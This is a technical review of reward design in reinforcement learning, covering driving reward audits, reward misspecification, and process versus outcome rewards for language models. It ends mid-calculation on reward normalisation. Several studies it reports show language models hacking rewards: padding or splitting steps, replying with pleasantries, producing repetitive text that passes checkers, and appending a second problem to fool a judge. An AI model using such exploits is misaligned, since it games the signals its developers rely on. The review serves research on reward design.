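Even a task reward that includes everything the designer cares about has to weigh those concerns against one another. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for each metre of progress, loses 1,000 for a crash and gets nothing for standing still. Driving then earns more than standing still whenever the car crashes less than once per kilometre. A car that crashed every 2 km would earn 2,000 for every 1,000 it lost, so a learner that could do no better would keep driving.

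Any set of weights implies exchange rates between outcomes. If the penalty is 1,000 for a crash and 2 for a hard stop, a crash counts the same as 500 hard stops, so braking hard is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 500. The crash penalty is also less severe than it sounds when compared with the reward for a journey.

### An audit of published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training cars by reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the undiscounted return of three trips: one where the car arrives safely, one where it drives well but crashes halfway, and one where it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked,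 although almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked.

One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The car received 1 per metre and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It lost 2 for leaving its lane completely and 0.00002 for a total wreck. On a 1 km trip, a car that reached 60 km/h, then left its lane and crashed halfway, received about 501 (500 + 3 − 2), while a car that stayed parked received 0.

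Arriving safely earned a reward of 1,003, so the reward still favoured safe driving if the car was capable of it. A crash ended the episode, and almost all of the penalty was the lost reward for the remaining distance. Crashing 10 metres from the destination therefore reduced the total reward by only about 12.

For the two rewards that passed this test, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk would make driving and staying parked equally good. That happens at the probability of success, p, for which

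return when parked = p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash

One of these rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 every fifth of a second and 10 for a collision, and it gained 1 for getting across. Waiting until time ran out returned −1, crossing returned 0.8 and crashing returned −10.1. Trying to cross therefore has the same expected return as waiting when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing covers about 20 metres, so driving was at least as good as waiting with up to one crash per 0.11 km. Under the other reward, from a system called LeTS-Drive, the limit was one crash per 1.02 km.

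For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates for American drivers. A typical 16- or 17-year-old has roughly one crash per 75,000 km. They multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the rate for a drunk driver of the same age, which gives roughly one crash per 2,000 km. Even under the strictest reward, a program that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score better by driving than by staying parked. At 1 point per metre, a designer who wanted the car to stay parked unless it could match the typical teenager would need a crash penalty of about 75 million points.

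The estimates are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths, and one of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game. But no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. The audit measures how much risk is acceptable under the rewards, not how often the trained cars crashed. A car may drive safely under a poor reward when doing so doesn't reduce its progress. The reward's trade-off between safety and progress matters when the two conflict, for instance when the car must decide whether to overtake or set out in fog.

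Low collision penalties help early in training, when the learner still crashes often. With a high penalty, it may correctly find that it does best by not moving, and then never learn to drive. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or with a small collision weight that is raised to its true value as the driving improves.

### Shaping, missing outcomes and money

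Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 papers used shaped rewards, such as rewards for staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the papers examined in detail used shaping, and none of those eight stated the true reward separately.

They advise rewarding outcomes instead of ways of achieving them, and defining any shaped reward separately. Designers should use a form of shaping with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping, and report both the true and the shaped return. Fuel costs and collisions are both outcomes, so trading one against the other can be worthwhile if the weights are right. Accepting more collisions to stay closer to the middle of the lane is never worthwhile, because nobody values lane position for its own sake.

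The audit also proposes checking for loopholes in trained behaviour, for outcomes the reward omits, such as passenger comfort, and for outcomes it counts twice, such as repair costs already included in a collision penalty. It treats trial-and-error tuning and incomplete descriptions as warning signs. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

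Expressing every outcome in money would make the exchange rates explicit. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so if a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passengers, a death counts as much as 11.6 million kilometres. But even with prices, a reward proportional to distance gives the same average return to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second taxi, and no weight on distance can express that preference.

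Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested two rewards for a simulated truck. The basic reward gave up to 1 point per one-second step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so the collision penalty equalled the reward for driving 250 metres at top speed. A truck that drove at top speed and crashed halfway along the 2.2 km route would score about 34 points, compared with zero for standing still. The second reward used realistic revenue and operating costs, including energy and staff.

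### Wrong weights compared with other errors

The audit calculated what rewards imply without training any learners. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained learners on nine deliberately flawed rewards, called proxies, and scored the learners on the true reward. They varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, to see whether more capable learners did more harm.

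They sorted the flaws into three kinds. A misweighted proxy covers the same concerns as the true reward but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with a scope error measures only part of the system, for example by tracking speed on highways while congestion builds up on local streets.

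Suppose the true reward deducts 1 for each minute of commuting and 1 for each unit of harsh acceleration. A gentle traffic controller gives a 20-minute commute with 4 units of harsh acceleration, and a rough one gives 18 minutes with 10 units, so their true rewards are −24 and −28. If the designer misweights the proxy by halving the weight on acceleration, the rewards become −22 and −23, and the gentle controller still scores higher. At a weight of 0.1 they are −20.4 and −19, and the rough controller scores higher. The ranking changes only when the weight falls below one third, so a fairly large error in the weight can have no effect on which controller is chosen.

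Changing weights doesn't fix an ontological error. In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a side road, and the proxy rewards average speed. Suppose ten highway cars travel at 25 metres per second if no car joins, and letting one in slows all eleven to 20. If the controller keeps the joining car stopped, the average is 250/11, or about 22.7, so the proxy reward is higher even though that car never arrives. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, smaller networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the ramp. A heavier penalty on acceleration would not have helped, because a stationary car doesn't accelerate.

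| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID restrictions | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
| *Riverraid* (Atari) | Smooth movement counts too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
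| COVID restrictions | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

As networks grew, proxy reward generally rose. True reward fell in one of the four misweighted cases and in four of the other five. A misweighted proxy still rewards improvement on every concern, so much of what a better learner achieves raises both rewards. But the table lists only one misweighted proxy for each flaw, and in the three cases where true reward did not fall, the weights may not have crossed the threshold at which it would.

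A "no" in the table also refers only to the effect of network size. When Pan and colleagues trained a learner for longer on the misweighted *Riverraid* reward, the learner's true reward first rose and then fell. They also labelled some of their trained policies as acceptable or problematic, judging each by its true reward relative to the others. Of the labelled policies trained on misweighted traffic rewards, 7 of 10 were problematic on one road network and 9 of 12 on another.

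Later researchers have reused the traffic task mainly to study the ontological error. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the traffic proxy is again average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same weights in the proxy and the true reward, which differ only in that the proxy uses speed and the true reward uses commuting time. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the effects of wrong weights.

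*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows theoretically that even a small error in the reward can draw a learner away from its goal. In its example, the learner earns a large reward, M, for reaching the final goal, but must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn M again. The proxy reward also gives a small amount for being at an intermediate stage, and staying there earns M/20 per step on average. If each visit to the final goal takes 1,000 steps, pursuing it earns about M/1,000 per step, so the learner earns about fifty times as much by staying at the intermediate stage.

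### Learning the task before the behaviour

The suggestion to raise the collision weight as driving improves has a close relative in robotics. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first train a robot on its task and only then add rewards for behaviour such as saving energy or moving smoothly. The total reward is

(1 − w) × base reward + w × auxiliary reward

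The base reward covers the task, including any shaping terms that help the robot learn it. In the first stage, w is 0. The second stage starts when the base reward has levelled off at more than 1.5 times the reward from random actions. During this stage, w rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The program stores the two rewards separately, so it can reuse old experience by recalculating the total at the current weight.

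The tests covered 12 standard control tasks, four robot-arm tasks and a wheeled robot driving around obstacles, all in simulation with three runs per setting. On the arm tasks with a final weight of 0.25, two-stage training had a higher average success rate than ordinary training (97.6 per cent against 62.1 per cent) and a higher average total reward (0.349 against 0.282). The ordinary learners had therefore missed policies that scored higher even on the reward they were trained on, which suggests that the penalties had stopped them from exploring.

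Freitag and colleagues then tested final weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On the arm tasks, ordinary learners did much worse at 0.25, while two-stage learners stayed near 100 per cent success. At higher weights the two-stage learners also succeeded less often, and at 0.75 success was near zero for every method. Learning the task first can't help if the weight makes it best to abandon the task, but the experiment doesn't establish that this caused the failures at 0.75. On the wheeled robot, two-stage learners did at least as well as ordinary learners at every weight.

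Freitag and colleagues kept the wheeled robot's reward of 10 for reaching the goal outside the formula, where a final weight of 0.5 would have cut it to 5. When they tried including it, one of their two learning algorithms had trouble with the task, and ignoring the goal became the better policy.

They also left out a penalty for collisions, because in their tests it hindered exploration without improving the final policy. A collision therefore only ends the episode early, much as in CARLA. To keep the robot from crashing immediately to escape further penalties, they scaled the other terms to range from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0.

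The two-stage method works best when the robot can learn the task without the behaviour terms, but including them hinders exploration. Freitag and colleagues note that Pathare and colleagues also tried adding reward terms in stages for their truck and found this largely ineffective.

### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

An engineer might reply that the implied exchange rates don't matter, because nobody keeps weights that produce a bad driver. Researchers behind eight of the audited papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams had trained a car, watched it, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied.

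Tuning does correct faults that show up often. A designer will notice within minutes if a car circles to collect a bonus, stays still or brakes hard at every junction. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and think tuning may be the reason. They also accept tuning when the shaped reward is defined separately, and when watching the car changes the designer's view of what the task is.

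Crashes are harder to tune for because they are rare. A car that crashes once per 1,000 km has a 90 per cent chance of completing a 100 km test without a crash. To be 95 per cent confident that a car crashes less than once per 75,000 km, an engineer would need to test it for about 225,000 km without a crash.

Rare crashes also barely affect the score. Suppose a car receives a reward of 1,000 per kilometre and crashes once per 100,000 km. Raising the crash penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 lowers its average reward from 999.99 to 999 per kilometre. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly proves that, when training policies that use softmax (a standard way of turning a network's scores into probabilities), a wrong reward for an initially improbable output has a negligible effect on the outcome. That limits the harm, but training also gives almost no sign that the reward is wrong. The error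 can matter later if the car moves to roads where crashes are more likely.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses what happens when a reward is used in situations it wasn't designed for. It treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations, and has the program plan cautiously in new ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for situations that expose a bad reward before the car meets them. In one, the car crashed on an almost empty road with only two other vehicles. A simple measure of difficulty rated some of the most useful test scenes as easy, so testing only in heavy traffic would have missed them.

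Short training runs can also hide a fault in the reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final car for longer than the cars they watched while tuning the reward. In *Riverraid*, the true reward rose at first, then fell as training continued.

An engineer watching a robot cannot see some kinds of harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a robot on it and revises it using feedback. Later rounds helped less, probably because they mostly adjusted weights. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on a set of simple arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks such as washing or scratching a patient. One robot scored well at scratching an itch even though it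 at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are very few, but more raters could not have seen the force on video either.

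## Language models rewarded for steps as well as results

In the scratching example, the robot's final score was good but didn't reflect what it did along the way. People who train language models can reward both the result and the steps that led to it. An outcome reward scores the finished product, such as the answer to a maths problem, while a process reward scores each intermediate step, such as a line of working or a use of a tool. A second language model, called a process reward model, often provides the step scores by reading the work so far and judging the latest step.

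Step rewards become more attractive as tasks get longer. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if an agent takes 60 turns to edit a video and the result scores slightly better than its other attempts, training reinforces all 60 turns, including the mistakes. With enough attempts, the agent still learns to avoid these mistakes, because they turn up more often in bad attempts than in good ones. But each attempt at a long task takes a lot of compute, and scoring every turn could teach the agent to avoid them much sooner.

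### Training a model to edit film trailers

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that also accepts images. They built 716 editing tasks for training and 81 for validation from 49 films and their released trailers. The validation tasks came from six films that the model had not trained on.

The model works on four types of task. In Content Selection, it picks the shots that belong in a stretch of trailer. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, the pictures are already fixed, and the model chooses dialogue, places the music, handles the joins between shots and renders the result. It has up to 100 turns to inspect the material with its tools and deliver its files. An attempt that delivers nothing scores zero.

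The advantage of each turn is

outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO advantage, calculated here from the final scores of eight attempts at the same task. The step advantage applies the same formula to the eight attempts' step scores at the same turn number. The multiplier λ is the mixing weight.

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied the step scores, giving each turn +1 for useful new evidence or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. Zhao and colleagues averaged three such scores for each turn. They trained one model on the outcome alone and one with λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 of 50, then fell to zero by update 30. It fell steeply at first, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25.

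| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Decayed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Rough Cut | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Fine Cut | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Attempts cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Average turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |

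With the fixed weight, nearly half of the attempts hit a limit on turns or text before the model had finished. In Content Selection, the model did worse than before training. An agent that submitted every candidate shot would have scored 0.478 on those tasks, almost exactly the fixed-weight model's score. During training, the model's step reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell after update 30.

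### Why the model kept looking

This could happen under the judge's scoring rules, where looking at new footage can earn +1, while saving a finished file may count as routine and earn 0. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of the eight attempts inspect something new and the eighth writes out its answer. The seven get a step advantage of +0.35 and the eighth gets −2.47. At λ = 0.5, the step term lowers the eighth attempt's combined advantage at that turn by 1.24. If half of the eight attempts eventually succeed and the rest score zero, each successful attempt gets an outcome advantage of 0.94. If the eighth attempt is one of them, the turn that completed it has a combined advantage of −0.30, so training makes the model less likely to finish at that point.

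In this example the sign changes at a λ of about 0.38. The step advantage also covers only the turn in question, so a turn that uses up the last of the budget gets no step penalty for the missing answer. Only the outcome term penalises the missing answer, and it spreads that penalty evenly over every turn.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model came to overuse inspection and reasoning, which had helped earlier, and so ran out of turns, but they don't test this explanation. The lengths of the attempts fit it. In Rough Cut, the fixed-weight model took 85 turns on average, compared with 38 for the model trained on outcomes alone.

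Fine Cut was the exception, as even the fixed weight improved on outcome-only training there, from 0.201 to 0.239. The untrained model already took 87 turns on it, so extra turns could do less harm. Telling good turns from bad could also help most on Fine Cut, because it had the most even mix of the two. Zhao and colleagues had the step judge label every turn in one round of the untrained model's attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how even the mix was, Fine Cut scored 0.65 and the other types scored between 0.30 and 0.39.

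The third model, trained with a decaying weight on the step reward, kept much of the behaviour it had learned from that reward. It viewed about 130 images per attempt, against 84 for the outcome-only model, and wrote longer reasoning than either of the other two. After update 30, viewing another image increased its reward only if doing so improved the edit.

The schedule resembles the one Knox and Stone used for human feedback, but Zhao and colleagues set its timing after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. An engineer with a new task would have to guess when to begin the decay. The decayed run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, which makes the comparison cleaner because the two runs share their first 20 updates. Each result comes from a single training run, and no run used a smaller fixed weight, so the study can't separate the benefit of decaying the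 weight from the benefit of a smaller weight.

### What the scores can support

A program scored Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing by comparing the model's choices with the real trailer, so the evidence that the fixed weight hurt Content Selection doesn't depend on a judge model's ratings. The evidence that the decayed weight helps is weaker, because almost nine tenths of its overall lead over outcome-only training comes from Fine Cut, where Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only judge.

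That judge graded each edit from 0 to 4 on points such as whether the dialogue was audible and whether the music suited the pictures. The same judge supplied the outcome reward in training, so part of the improvement could reflect its biases rather than better editing. Evaluating each task four times reduces the effect of random variation in the agent's attempts but can't remove a consistent bias in the judge. Zhao and colleagues used different models for step scores and outcome scores, but both are Gemini models and may share biases.

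The task involves sound, but the agent can't hear. Its audio tools return transcripts, loudness figures and descriptions of the music, and the step judge had no audio either. Only the outcome judge watched and listened to the finished edit, so only it could notice if the music drowned out a line of dialogue. Having an editor listen to a sample of the Fine Cut results would be a useful check on the 0.293.

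### Adding up step scores

The trailer study credited each turn only with its own score. The more traditional approach credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show how this goes wrong in mathematics in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on a large set of human judgments of individual steps, then used its scores to train language models.

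One of their examples has nine steps. The first three plan the solution, and the other six carry it out with several mistakes. The table gives each step's score and the sum of scores from that step onwards. Training subtracts a baseline from this sum to get the step's advantage.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
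| Sum from here on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

The answer is wrong, but the response still earns a total reward of 2.54. All three planning steps get positive advantages, and all six solution steps get negative ones, including the two that are correct. If the model had stopped after its plan, it would have earned 2.71. Plans score well because there is little in them to get wrong, so a model trained on these sums learns to write plans without solving the problems.

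PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, replaces the sum with the minimum, so a response is worth as much as its worst step. The idea came from how people already use process reward models to choose among finished answers, usually by comparing their lowest step scores. Here the worst score is −0.70, and adding well-phrased plans cannot raise it. The worst step and every step before it get that value, while later steps get zero.

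In practice, a softened version of the minimum is used, which multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with T a small positive number. The weights in a response add up to 1, and as T shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The rest of the training code can still add up rewards as before. With T = 1, every step in the example gets a negative advantage, between −0.05 and −0.32, and the largest in magnitude is at step 5, the first mistake. The experiments used T = 0.1, which is closer to a true minimum.

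Taking the minimum also keeps long responses from scoring higher just because they are long. Thirty steps that score 0.9 each add up to 27, but their minimum is still 0.9.

### How the minimum failed in turn

With summed step scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. Using the minimum step score instead of the sum, training on step scores alone reached 49.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for training on final-answer checks alone. It also matched the accuracy of final-answer training on one of the benchmarks in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

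But every run that relied on step scores alone eventually failed. In one, at training step 270, correctness dropped sharply while the step reward rose. The models had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model. It scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so a pleasantry scores well because it contains no error.

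Taking the minimum of the step scores probably contributes. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a model that is likely to make mathematical mistakes does best by writing very little. In the nine-step example, the plan alone would have had a minimum of 0.75. Taking the minimum stops padding from being rewarded but still rewards writing very little, although this took much longer to cause problems.

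The remedy was to check the final answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems and add that reward to the step scores. A reply of "Happy Birthday" then fails on every problem with a known answer. Since nothing in a problem shows whether its answer will be checked, training does not favour that reply. This mix gave each of the three models tested its best average score, which was 53.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

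That last figure makes the mix look somewhat better than it is. The score on one benchmark, AMC23, rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent, while the averages across the other four are within one point of each other for step scores, answer checks and the mix. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, so the step-only scores come from before those models broke down.

### Splitting work into more steps

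A designer might instead average the step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried this with a reward of

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (overall verdict)

The verdict is 1 if the reward model classifies the answer as right and 0 if not. The same model produces both parts of the reward, so the 60 per cent is its prediction of whether the answer is right, made without comparing the answer with a known solution.

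The trained model learned to break its work into smaller steps. Rahman and colleagues give an example of a problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines. Splitting easy work adds correct steps, so one mistake among 39 steps lowers the reward less than one among 19. This mix gave the lowest accuracy of the four reward designs they compared.

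Splitting steps raises the reward only slightly, but GRPO magnifies the difference by dividing by the spread of rewards within the group. With a favourable verdict and one bad step, the reward is 0.979 for 19 steps and 0.990 for 39. If all 16 responses to a problem get the same verdict and half use each length, the longer ones get an advantage of about +1 and the shorter ones about −1, just as they would if the longer half were right and the shorter half wrong. When the verdicts agree, the step share therefore determines the advantages by itself, whatever weight the designer gave it.

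Another design had the opposite effect, and the model soon packed everything into a single step. The design divided each step's reward by the number of steps in the solution, then compared steps across all the solutions in a group. Each step in a perfect ten-step solution therefore earned 0.1, whereas the only step in a perfect one-step solution earned 1. Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse when they subtracted an average reward for every step, which penalised responses with more steps.

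So the model can also exploit the number of steps. It decides where one step ends and the next begins, and any formula that counts steps gives it an incentive to move those boundaries. Summing scores favours many steps that score well, averaging favours many trivial ones, and dividing each reward by the number of steps can favour a single step. The trailer agent's turns are somewhat harder to redefine, since each is a separate request to the model, but the agent could still take more of them.

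### Weights that worked, and for whom

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, varied the weight directly. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, using

λ × (share of steps correct) + (1 − λ) × (final answer correct)

| Weight on steps, λ | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
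| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% |

More weight on steps gave better final answers, even though the step reward didn't explicitly require a final answer. This is the reverse of what happened in the trailer study, most likely because of how Palandye and colleagues scored the steps. A program compared each calculation with the problem's worked solution. Polite remarks and plans don't match anything in that solution. The last calculation in a school problem usually gives the answer, so a response with every step right nearly always has the right answer too. The scoring also penalised responses that used more than one and a half times as many steps as the worked solution.

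Answer checks also provide a weak training signal for a model this small. Each problem had only five attempts per update, and if all five answers were wrong, the checks provided no signal at all. The step reward could still score an attempt with three sound calculations higher than one with none.

The dip at 0.1 is puzzling, because a little step reward did worse than none. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but then it is hard to see why the conflict disappeared at 0.5. The 4.5-point gap is larger than the choice of test questions would usually produce, but training runs also vary, and one run at each weight is too few to rank neighbouring weights reliably. The general advantage of step rewards is still large enough to take seriously.

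A model could also reach high accuracy with untidy reasoning. On a sample of 45 problems, a model judge rated only 22 per cent of the step-only model's chains of reasoning as logically sound, compared with 60 per cent at λ = 0.9 and 40 per cent for the answer-only model. The step-only model tended to repeat itself and digress before reaching the right calculation. Putting a small weight on the answer may have encouraged more direct reasoning.

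*OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a step reward that is harder to earn by adding unnecessary steps. The model answers questions by searching over several turns. After each search, it tries to answer the question from what it has found so far, and a program scores that attempt against the known answer. The step reward is the change in this score, multiplied by a weight α.

Suppose the trial answers score 0 before any search, then 0.4, 0.4 and 1 after the first, second and third. With α = 0.6, the three searches earn 0.24, 0 and 0.36. The second earns nothing because it didn't improve the answer. If a search had lowered the score, the penalty would have cancelled the reward for recovering afterwards. The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total is always α times the difference between the last trial score and the first.

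The potential-based shaping theorem doesn't fully apply here, because Zhang and colleagues don't reset the potential to zero at the end. This leaves a bonus for finishing with enough information to answer well. The bonus rewards nearly the same thing as the reward for the final answer, so raising α mostly rewards the same achievement more heavily and earlier. The model can still cheat in one way, by answering badly before searching so that the later improvement looks larger. Zhang and colleagues also reward the model for each trial answer, which discourages this.

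The best α was 0.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for one with 14 billion. Larger models may need less guidance between the question and the answer, which would also fit the large benefit of step rewards for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. However, three models from two studies are weak evidence for a rule, and step rewards helped the 9-billion-parameter trailer model on its longest task but mostly hurt it on the others.

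These weights aren't on a common scale. In the trailer study, 0.5 multiplies a step advantage already divided by its own spread, while in *ScalePRM*, 0.4 is a share of the reward before any such division. Whether the two rewards are normalised separately or together also matters, as the next section explains. Even so, a weight of 0.9 on checked steps helped on GSM8K, and a weight of 0.4 on judged steps did harm in *ScalePRM*. The quality of the step check seems to matter much more than the weight on the step reward.

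### When the outcome reward is the weak part

The outcome reward also has loopholes, although this report has so far mostly treated it as the reliable signal that step rewards corrupt. A check on the final answer gives full reward for a lucky guess, or for two errors that cancel, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning along with the right answer.

Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue studied this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025). They used artificial problems built from known elementary operations, so a program could check a model's working step by step. They mixed this process check into the outcome reward to stop models from earning reward with invalid reasoning. The mixtures reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more faithful to the problem.

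Combining an outcome reward with a score for valid steps helps training favour sound reasoning over lucky guesses. Suppose two responses reach the right answer in ten steps, but only two steps are valid in the first and all ten are valid in the second. An outcome reward gives both 1. With equal weights on the answer and the share of valid steps, they get 0.6 and 1. A third response, with nine valid steps and a final slip that makes the answer wrong, gets 0.45, which is still below the first. Raising the weight on steps to 0.8 reverses that order, giving the third response 0.72 and the first 0.36. Someone training a tutor might welcome this change, but it would not suit someone who needs correct invoice totals. Gating, which rewards a correct answer only when every step is valid, avoids the choice but brings back the sparse reward that step scores were meant to relieve.

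Cheng and colleagues saw an answer check fail more abruptly. In a run that used both rewards, with the step rewards doubled, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that still contained the right answer, so the checker passed them. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such response. Giving zero reward to responses flagged as repetitive didn't help much, because the model began producing forms of repetition that the detector missed. The process reward model might in principle have caught them, but its training data contained nothing similar.

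In *ScalePRM*, the language model exploited an outcome signal that came from the reward model's verdict. When Rahman and colleagues used this verdict alone and did not restrict the response format, the language model learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could solve. The reward model wrongly gave full marks on the basis of the second solution, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this behaviour.

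With that rule in place, the verdict became a better training signal than answer checks. A maths model trained with a reward model that assessed each step in writing before giving a verdict averaged 47.4 per cent accuracy over six benchmarks, against 43.9 per cent for training on answer checks. One possible reason is that working through the steps first makes the reward model less likely to approve a lucky guess. The step checks influence the verdict but carry no reward of their own, so splitting a step in two gains nothing directly.

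### Where the loophole was in each study

| Study | Reward that the model exploited | Why it could |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Judged steps | Further inspection kept earning credit, whether or not the model finished |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judged steps, and once the answer check | Plans and pleasantries contain few errors; the checker ignored repetition |
| Rahman and colleagues | Judged steps and the judged verdict | The model chose how to divide its steps and could add a second problem |
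| Palandye and colleagues | None clearly | Steps had to match a worked solution |
| Zhang and colleagues | None clearly | Gains and losses cancelled, and known answers set the score |
| Zhang, Neubig and Yue | Answer check | Invalid reasoning could still end in the right answer |

In each case of exploitation, the model could raise one reward through an action that did not help with the task, and the other reward was too weak to discourage that action or did not detect it. This happened with both outcome and step rewards, but step rewards failed more often in these studies, largely because language models judged the steps while programs could check many of the results. Step rewards remained reliable where a program could check the steps too.

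Whether it is wise to let the step reward's weight decay depends on which signal is sounder. In the trailer study, the outcome score was sounder, so fading the step reward removed the signal the learner was exploiting. In the study by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, the step check was there to catch lucky guesses that the answer check would accept. The same schedule would have removed the step check halfway through training, and the model could have gone back to guessing.

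## Correctness and format rewards: how normalisation changes the weight

Whether a training algorithm normalises rewards separately or together can make a large difference, for example when a model learns to call tools. A tool call is a short structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a weather lookup for Paris on Friday. Another program then runs the call, so the model has to get it right and put it in the part of its output which that program reads.

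In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correctness and format together, using 4,000 questions with known correct tool calls. The correctness reward, which is the specification signal here, ran from −3 to 3 depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the correct call. The format reward, which is auxiliary, was 1 if the reasoning, the tool calls and the reply to the user all appeared inside the required markers and in the right order, and 0 if not.

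### How GRPO alters the written weight

When GRPO is used with several rewards, it usually adds them up before subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two responses have totals of 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Therefore, if one response in the group satisfies neither the correctness nor the format requirement, the other gets no more reinforcement for satisfying both than for satisfying only one.

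The same division can remove a weight altogether, as with the share of correct steps in *ScalePRM*. Suppose a model writes eight responses to a hard question. None is correct and two have the right format, which earns a reward of w. The mean is 2w/8, or 0.25w. Two responses are 0.75w above it and six are 0.25w below it, so the standard deviation is

√[(2 × 0.5625w² + 6 × 0.0625w²)/8] = 0.433w

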